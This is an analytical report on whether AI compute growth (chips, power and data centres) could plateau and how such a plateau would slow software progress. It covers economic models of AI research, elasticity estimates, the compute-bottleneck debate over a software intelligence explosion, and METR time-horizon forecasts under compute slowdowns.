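Companies can sometimes build data centres much faster than is typical. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Other projects take far longer, such as Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI puts at four to five years from start to finish.

Suppliers have already started most of the factories and power stations that will open in 2027, so a lack of new investment today would affect 2028 and later years. A plateau within the next twelve months would more likely come from a sudden loss of supply, a collapse in demand, or widespread delays to projects under construction.

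### Ten times the scale, one more year

Larger projects depend on slower steps. A company spending $30 million can rent chips almost at once. One spending a few billion dollars has to build a data centre, and one spending $300 billion may need chip factories that don't exist yet. Epoch AI estimated from such comparisons in 2025 that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

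The delay adds up because investors want to see results before paying for the next step. If a company increases its compute tenfold, deploys new models and waits to see what they earn, a longer lead time postpones every later decision. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035.

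The effect hasn't clearly appeared yet. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies have also committed to enormous purchases years in advance, as Anthropic's contracts show, so they are not waiting for the results of one step before ordering the next. Epoch AI acknowledged that the lead times might grow only half as fast as it expected. Physical delays remain, though, and ordering early doesn't speed up the delivery of a turbine once its manufacturer is fully booked.

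### Supply in late 2026

Neither chips nor power had reached a plateau by late 2026. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips begin to sell in volume. In November, Epoch AI estimated that total compute capacity was growing 2.6 times a year. It had earlier calculated an average of about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so the world is already in the slower-growth case, the mildest of the four. *Europe 2031* projects that compute growth will keep slowing, to only 1.25 times a year in 2031.

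Memory is the scarcest part of the chip supply chain. All three memory manufacturers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. It also expects advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years as Rubin and other new chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

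Warnings about power have grown stronger since the summer. Bryant cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that US data-centre developers will have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run all the chips the bank expects to be sold. Half of the large data-centre projects announced for 2026 had not started construction by October, and first-time developers are building almost half of the US pipeline by capacity. Goldman Sachs counts 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed since January, 76 of them in connection with local opposition. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October named power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as constraints.

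Even a one-third shortfall in new power would not amount to a plateau. AI 2027 forecasts that data centres will add 33 GW in 2027. If the shortfall applied worldwide, they would add only 22 GW. If operators left all their existing chips running, they could switch on 40 million of the 60 million new H100e, doubling the running stock to 80 million. If they instead installed all the new chips and switched off the least efficient old ones, they could run about 86 million H100e, 14% less than forecast.

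It is harder to say whether chips or power set the limit today. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that manufacturers are making more chips than there are places to put them, but Nvidia says supply is holding back its growth, and memory makers could sell more than they produce. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which shows that working compute is scarce, but a shortage of either chips or power could be the cause. Both accounts could be right if chips are the limit worldwide and power is the limit at many American sites. The clearest evidence of a general power shortage would be a growing stock of new chips in warehouses, but so far that is mostly a prediction.

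### How AI 2027's figures compare with events

AI 2027's chip forecast has held up well. It projected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million by then, and that about 16 million were running, assuming chips enter use one quarter after sale. If the running stock grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2026, it would end the year at about 42 million, close to the projected 40 million.

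| | AI 2027 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025, million H100e | 18 | 20 sold, 16 running |
| Growth of the stock in 2026 | 2.2 times | 2.6 times in a year |
| Growth of packaging capacity in 2025 | 2 times | 1.9 times |
| AI data-centre power around the end of 2025 | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| Spending on AI data centres in 2026 | $600 billion | $765 billion or more |

The forecast was also right that TSMC would expand packaging faster than it had announced.

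AI 2027's figures for power and money were too low. *Europe 2031* puts AI data centre capacity at the start of 2026 at about 30 GW, twice AI 2027's number. One likely reason is that AI 2027 underestimated how much power older chips need. It allowed 1,000 watts per H100e for the chips of 2024. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but Epoch AI finds that a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, or about 1,400 watts per H100. Less efficient Chinese chips explain part of the gap too, since China has about 11% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% measured in H100e.

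The underestimate makes a power shortage more likely, because growth in compute has needed more electricity than AI 2027 allowed for. But if 30 GW was running only 16 to 20 million H100e, there was also more inefficient hardware to replace. At 600 watts per H100e, the same 30 GW could run 50 million. Compute could then grow more during an energy plateau than the freeze calculation suggests, provided that factories could supply the chips.

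Lee and Greenbaum's baseline for 2026 spending is $765 billion, and Epoch AI expects the annual rate to approach $1 trillion. Companies are paying at least a quarter more than AI 2027 projected for a similar amount of compute, which is consistent with the shortages of memory, electricians and building sites.

### Is power a ceiling or a cost?

Some analysts think AI companies can easily afford power, and the arithmetic supports this. Lee and Greenbaum assume $80,500 for each Rubin chip with its share of the server, $15 million per megawatt for the data centre, and $2,500 per kilowatt for new generation. At 3.6 kilowatts per chip, the data centre costs $54,000 per chip and the generation $9,000, so power is about 6% of the $143,500 total. If on-site generation cost twice as much as a grid supply, the total would rise by only 6%, and a company that earns far more than that from running its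 chips a year earlier would gladly pay.

Companies are already paying to get around bottlenecks. Caterpillar and Bloom Energy have growing backlogs of orders for on-site generation, and top electricians earn $750,000 a year. In Lee and Greenbaum's base case, bottlenecks slow the build-out and make it more wasteful, because companies sometimes pay for the same capacity twice, but the final build-out is not much smaller.

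The objection is that money buys power only when someone can deliver it. When every turbine manufacturer has a full order book, a higher bid only changes which buyer is served first. Total supply grows only after manufacturers expand their factories, and they may hesitate to expand for a boom that could end before the new factories pay for themselves. High prices also do little to overcome local opposition, which Goldman linked to most of the projects that developers cancelled or delayed. Power is thus close to a fixed limit over one year and mostly a matter of cost over five or more. A rapid takeoff would take months or a few years, so neither description quite fits it.

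Longer-term assessments are more reassuring. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the science of advanced AI, finds that the current growth of AI compute is feasible until about 2030. Goldman expects the power demand of data centres of all kinds to rise by 170% between 2025 and 2030, or about 22% a year, with over 60% of that growth in the United States. But companies and governments still have to make the necessary decisions in time. The median American power project that applies for a grid connection today would begin operating in late 2031. Most of the new power for data centres before 2030 will therefore have to come from projects already in the queue, from generators on site, or from other countries.

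## How far software progress depends on compute

If the supply of chips or power stopped growing, AI companies could still make their models more capable with better software. But there are three reasons to think the plateau would affect software progress too, even though many forecasts list it and compute growth as separate inputs, as if they were independent.

Researchers need compute for experiments because they often can't tell whether a new method works until they have trained a model with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

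Some improvements that save little compute in a small model may also save a great deal in a large one, so a company that stops enlarging its training runs stops gaining the extra savings that come with larger scale.

Finally, a company usually has to train a new model to apply an improvement. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), warn that each generation could take months to train, though they think workarounds exist. For example, a company could train for one month instead of four. On the same hardware, that would use a quarter of the compute, a loss of 0.6 orders of magnitude that rapid software progress could soon make up. Training time is therefore probably the least serious of the three problems.

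### The law of motion for software

Most models of software progress use an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for innovation in 1995:

growth rate of S = R^λ / S^β

Here S is software efficiency and R is research effort, in units that make the formula match today's growth rate. The diminishing returns exponent, β, sets how fast improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half as much growth once software efficiency has doubled. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

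Suppose λ and β are both 1 and software efficiency has been tripling every year. Research effort must then have been tripling too, to keep up with the rising difficulty. If effort stopped growing, software efficiency would grow by a smaller percentage each year, reaching 2.1 times its starting level after one year instead of 3 times, and 4.3 times after three years instead of 27.

The ratio λ/β, or r, measures the returns to research. Doubling all the research ever done multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If AI does all the research, more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers. Progress would then accelerate if r is above 1 and slow if r is below 1, provided nothing else limited it.

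Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an article for Epoch AI. When they used the number of published papers to measure research effort, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but all three were very uncertain. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's compute and staff since late 2022. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, these rates give:

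r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The numbers in the formula are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. The result is too close to 1 to be conclusive. It also describes a period in which compute and staff grew together, whereas in a plateau only labour would grow.

### A hundred times the labour with the same compute

What happens next depends on how well labour can replace compute. The simplest assumption is the Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies the two inputs:

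R = K^α × L^(1−α)

Suppose research effort is proportional to K^α L^(1−α), where K is experiment compute, L is labour and α is the weight on compute. If the weights are equal and AI raises labour 100-fold while compute stays fixed, research effort rises 10-fold (√100). With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute, it rises only 4.6-fold. Research effort has no upper limit in either case, but each further gain takes much more labour.

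The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form is more general:

R = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and abundant labour can make up for scarce compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling that more labour cannot raise. When σ is exactly 1, the CES form becomes Cobb-Douglas.

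The table shows the effect of more labour when the weights are equal.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | ρ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 35 times | No limit |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
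| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | No change | No change |

Small differences in σ matter more as labour grows. With 100 times the labour, lowering σ from 1 to 0.83 reduces research effort from 10 times its starting level to 6 times. With 100,000 times the labour, the same change reduces it from 316 times to 20 times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress would accelerate without limit on fixed hardware. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

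- If σ is above 1, λ/β must be above 1.
- If σ is 1, (1−α)λ/β must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative.

If β were negative, improvements would get easier to find as software got better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. Under the Cobb-Douglas condition, giving compute a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill do, divides every estimate of r by three. Their estimate of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and all their other central estimates fall below 1 too.

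AI labour also runs on compute. A company with fixed hardware can get 100 times as much AI labour only by making its models run on less compute or by taking chips from other uses. Companies have already started to reallocate chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started very small, and further growth on that scale would leave nothing for experiments.

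### The argument over a compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson, who thinks compute might not stop a software intelligence explosion, lays out the opposing case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It has four premises:

1. AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and one can't easily replace the other.
2. The elasticity of substitution is about as low as in other industries.
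3. The number of useful experiments can't grow while hardware is fixed.
4. There is no good way to improve AI without large experiments.

Few people dispute that AI research needs experiments, but there is disagreement about how far thinking can replace them. Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that an elasticity that low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ, a related measure of substitutability, run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit AI research to between 2 and 100 times its current speed.

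Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates are also higher than short-run ones, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise production around a cheap input, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks. Economists also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter. Among eight AI researchers surveyed, the median guess was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

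Davidson also argues that the speed limits implied by economists' estimates are too low. Unlimited superhuman researchers could choose better experiments, stop failures early, run smaller tests and optimise every piece of code. Davidson finds it implausible that these improvements would speed up progress by less than a factor of 10, and so expects ρ to be between −0.2 and 0.

That conclusion depends on the weight given to compute, which Davidson sets at one half. With that weight and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds and the same ρ, the ceiling is 1.5⁵, or 7.6 times, which is below Davidson's minimum. Someone who accepts both the weight of two-thirds and a ceiling of at least 10 has to believe that ρ is above about −0.18. The answer therefore depends on how short of compute researchers already are, as well as on the elasticity of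 substitution.

The ceiling in the table depends most on the third premise, that the number of experiments is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Progress would then accelerate as long as λ/β is above 1, and the ceiling would never apply.

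Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. Better software doesn't increase their number, because it makes the largest runs more powerful too and the experiments have to keep up. Whitfill and Wu write the number of such experiments as:

E = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is how many times smaller than the largest run a useful experiment can be. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest run is good enough, x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. But if AI researchers could keep increasing x by learning the same lessons from ever smaller experiments, the number of useful experiments they could run would keep growing even on fixed hardware.

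Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were a serious bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it apparently hasn't. However, the measured progress may have come partly from larger training runs, which weakens this argument.

Davidson replies to the fourth premise that researchers need only one way to make progress with little compute. They might write better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work) or have models generate better training data. This is reasonable, but nobody has shown how much progress such methods can produce.

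Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective compute grows by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year on fixed hardware. Ho is more sceptical and expects strong bottlenecks, but in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. That is within Davidson's range, so they disagree less about the outcome than their arguments suggest.

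### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 company-years of data. σ is 2 if companies use 2% more compute per employee when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute.

Two versions of the model give opposite results. When the input is raw compute, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. When the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

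The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to pay, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to pay because the largest models grew so quickly. Companies bought so much more compute that its share of their costs rose despite the lower price. But if the price is measured per near-frontier experiment, companies were spending a larger share of their budget on something that was getting more expensive, which people probably do only when they can't do without it.

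The raw-compute version uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the result. Doing so changed the result completely, which favours the second version. However, that version has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies a ratio of about nine to one. An error of the same size every year wouldn't matter, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the estimate.

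Both researchers later joined Cunningham's team, which calls their findings inconclusive and suggests better tests. A company could give teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

A plateau could slow software progress even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models needed 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 for the same performance. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. All of them together,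 including the change of network design, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold.

They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew. The most important change was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to the Transformers behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to the large models of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data contributes a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any scale contribute only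 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of that comes from the first two, whose benefits depend on scale.

Some software progress depends on compute even though it looks independent. Suppose companies kept using one modern Transformer design and made their training runs 4.1 times larger each year. Measured against an LSTM, software efficiency would appear to rise by 63% a year, although nobody had invented anything. If the training runs stopped growing, the apparent progress would stop immediately. A forecast that extrapolates compute growth and this kind of software progress separately will miss the loss of software progress when compute stops growing.

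This does not mean that a plateau would remove 88% of software progress. Researchers still had to invent the Transformer, which was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels. The estimate also extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used less than 10^17 FLOP to 2023 models that used about 10^22, so a small error in the slope has a large effect. The abstract of the conference version gives a total gain of 6,930, about twice the current figure. The study also stops in 2023, before companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

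Scale also affects which ideas researchers discover. A method that helps only large models looks unimpressive in a small test, so a company short of compute might discard it. Ho also cites a researcher on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 who said that many ideas look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. Both problems make it harder to raise x, the amount researchers can learn from small experiments.

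Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected their compute to keep growing. During a long plateau, they would have good reason to look for methods that suit a fixed budget, as university laboratories already do. Past progress would then be a poor guide to progress during the plateau, although the search for new methods might take time to produce results.

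Better data may be another way around the limit. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if software efficiency improves tenfold a year (Ho's best guess), the later model should be about a million times as efficient. The differences in design seem far too small to explain a gain that large. Ho suspects that much of it came from filtered, specially written and AI-generated training data. Models also improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale. This is some of the best evidence that software could keep improving during a plateau, although total compute for experiments and for generating data was still growing at the time.

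### Laboratories with little compute

Companies that can't buy enough chips offer something close to a natural experiment. Chinese developers are the main example, because American export controls restrict their access to the best chips. Even so, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. If a company can keep pace with less compute, perhaps a plateau in chips would slow software progress only a little.

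Other measurements show followers catching up with relatively little compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to match an existing level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, compared with the usual estimate of about 3 for earlier years.

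Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", makes these results hard to interpret. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the student's training compute, so this looks like a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain. But the gain depends on the teacher's training run, which somebody else may have paid for.

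Distillation is also much better for catching up than for moving ahead. As Ho explains, it lets a developer reach an existing level of capability more cheaply, but the company with the strongest model has nothing stronger to learn from. A follower can also copy published methods and hire experienced people. Its progress therefore depends partly on the leader's compute, so a plateau that stopped the leader would eventually slow the follower too.

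*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how large this effect could be. In its model of an American and a Chinese AI programme, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's knowledge and 19% from its own research. The 81% is an illustration rather than a measurement, because it follows from assumptions about how quickly the follower would catch up if the leader stopped.

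How Chinese companies use their compute may be more informative than how fast they catch up. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that these companies, like OpenAI, spend most of their research and development compute on experiments. Companies with so few chips should have cut back on experiments if thinking were a good substitute. But no one has yet published a clean test, which would follow a developer with little compute and no access to stronger models as it tried to advance the frontier.

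### Is the feedback loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing between the CES and Cobb-Douglas forms. They ask whether a small improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a larger one, with compute and human labour held fixed. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability > 1

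They set the returns to research at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Data on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) put the last term at about 6.5, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to become about 15% more productive with each step of that size.

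The actual effect seems to be smaller. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. If AI made engineers four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, although the effect of each point is probably growing.

This conclusion depends on how fast software has been improving. If software efficiency has been improving tenfold a year while research inputs have only tripled, the returns to research are 2.1 instead of 1. The required gain then drops from 15% to about 7% a point, and the reported gain of 9% would be enough. If AI had only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point, which is below both requirements. All these figures come from a period when experiment compute was growing. In a plateau, each improvement in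 AI would probably help less as experiments became scarcer relative to labour.

In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents' costs included experiments, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of compute, but it shows on a small scale that spending more on AI agents can quickly stop producing improvements.

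### Elasticities in published models

Modellers have mostly chosen their elasticities by judgment. Some treat compute as the only research input, so in their models software progress slows as soon as compute growth does. The December 2025 AI Futures Model treats coding labour and experiment compute as mild complements but multiplies the result by research taste. Better taste gets more from the same experiments, so limited compute doesn't cap progress until software approaches its physical limits. The model's estimate of what coding labour alone can do is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times for the speed-up from an unlimited supply.

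Similar numbers can also measure different things. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, σ is below 1, but it measures substitution between research tasks. The model omits experiment compute, so it can't show what a plateau would do.

| Model | Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | Other important assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | 1 | No ceiling on research effort |
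| Davidson | 0.83 to 1 | Equal weights on labour and compute |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1 | Weight of two-thirds on compute |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 (estimated) | Research compute is a third of training compute |
| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments | −0.10 (estimated) | The same, so the number of experiments never changes |
| AI Futures Model | 0.87 (median) | Exponents of 0.65 on compute and 0.5 on coding labour; research taste multiplies the result |
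| Kwa's model for METR | 1 | Exponents on labour and compute vary between simulations |
| Gan | None; compute is the only input | Four times the research compute doubles the pace at a given capability |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | None; no experiment compute | Elasticity between research tasks is below 1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | None assumed | One ECI point must raise research effort by 15% for self-sustaining acceleration |

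## A plateau before AI research is automated

If chips or power plateaued before AI could do most AI research, training runs would stop growing and software progress would slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, combine these effects into a simple rule for METR's time horizon. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon grows half as fast, so a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14.

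### Deriving the rule

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon H depends on effective compute:

H = F(S × C)

Here S is software efficiency, C is training compute, and F can be any smooth function. The second is the law of motion for software, with experiment compute K as the only research input:

growth rate of S ∝ K^λ / S^β

The rule follows in four steps.

1. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rate of H is then γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of S).
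2. Software can grow at a steady rate only if K^λ and S^β grow equally fast. Over time, the growth rate of S therefore settles at λ/β times the growth rate of K.
3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, C and K both grow as fast as the total. This gives: growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute.
4. From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute.

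Over those years, the time horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew about 3.3-fold a year, so the multiplier γ × (1 + λ/β) is close to 1. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which gives a reasonably close multiplier of 0.89.

With a multiplier of 1, the time horizon doubles whenever a company's research compute doubles. The table applies this to the supply cases worked out earlier, assuming the company's research compute grows at the rate shown.

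| Case | Compute growth per year | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Trend of 2019–2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| World's AI compute in late 2026 | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| Flat chip production, company's share rising 1.5-fold a year | 2.4 times, falling to 1.9 by the third year | 9 months, rising to 13 |
| Flat chip production, constant share | 1.6 times, falling to 1.3 by the third year | 17 months, rising to 34 |
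| Flat power, with steady replacement of old chips | 1.26 to 1.4 times | 25 to 36 months |
| Flat stock of chips | None | No growth |

These are long-run rates, and software progress takes time to reach them. If λ is 1, roughly half of the remaining adjustment happens each time compute doubles. If compute growth halves, the time horizon's growth rate at first drops by only a quarter, because hardware and software each supply about half of the growth in effective compute. The doubling time rises from 7 months to a little over 9, then approaches 14 months over the next few years as software progress slows too.

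Whitfill and colleagues leave out this lag because it lasts only months when compute is growing quickly. It matters much more in a complete plateau, because the rule then predicts no long-run progress, while software would keep improving for years at a falling rate.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The rule holds only if γ is constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share nearly the same methods, so software efficiency is fixed and only training compute varies. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

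They inferred Qwen's time horizons from its scores on other benchmarks and ran METR's own tasks on Llama, though less carefully than METR normally does. Across the 30 data points, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark.

The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all the Llama models on the same amount of text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss, the usual measure of prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949.

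They consider the result consistent with the rule but not decisive. It comes from only two model families, and some of the flattening remained after the adjustment. When they allowed γ to fall as compute rises, the fit improved to 0.972. The models are also from 2024, before reinforcement learning took up much of the training budget.

A more serious limitation is that the test covers only the direct effect of training compute. It provides no evidence that software progress depends on experiment compute, an assumption that accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown. If software kept improving at its old rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to only about 9 months.

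The historical trends cannot settle this either. Compute, research staff and revenue all grew roughly exponentially over the same period as the time horizon, so its growth was proportional to each of them. The estimate of software progress from the same data is also very uncertain, with a central value of 3.5-fold a year and a 95% confidence interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers as a second input. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They point out that hiring would probably slow along with compute, since the same investment pays for both, and this would bring the figure back towards 50%.

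This version still leaves out AI labour. With compute as the main or only research input, even millions of AI researchers could not speed up software progress, so the model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and their forecast applies only until such an explosion begins, if one does.

### A forecast from OpenAI's own budget

Whitfill and colleagues turned the rule into dates using OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep rising at its rate from 2018 to 2025, and that after 2030 compute would grow as fast as in the projection's last year. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The forecast therefore describes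 a milder case than a plateau, in which compute would stop growing.

The delays are still large. AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them with 80% reliability arrives 7 years later than the trend implies. One-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by only about 2 years, or by 7 years if γ falls as compute rises. The delays would be shorter if γ rose instead, which matters because the AI Futures Project expects superexponential growth in the time horizon.

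Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. They also published a web tool that converts any compute path, in FLOP or dollars, into a forecast of the time horizon.

### Why later milestones slip more

A slowdown delays only the progress that remains when it begins. If n doublings of the time horizon remain, and the doubling time rises from T₁ to T₂, the delay is:

n × (T₂ − T₁)

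If the doubling time goes from 7 to 14 months, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months later, and one six doublings away arrives 42 months later.

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports that time horizons are roughly five times shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. The difference is 2.3 doublings, so the 80% milestone is delayed by a further 16 months in this example. In the forecast based on OpenAI's budget, the delay is about 3 years longer at 80% than at 50%. This suggests each doubling takes almost two years after the slowdown, although the published dates are too rounded to give a precise figure.

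A slowdown also makes errors in today's measurements shift forecast dates further. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, which take about 8 months at the old pace and 17 months at half that pace.

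The gap between benchmarks and real work could matter even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with data on the research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data. Closing that gap would take five doublings, or about 3 years if each takes 7 months and 6 years if each takes 14. Naam also finds that between June and October the real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If automating research depends on real work, it is further away than METR's chart suggests, and more of the remaining progress would have to happen during a plateau.

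### Time horizons and spending in 2026

Time horizons have grown much faster than the forecast's starting trend. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026.

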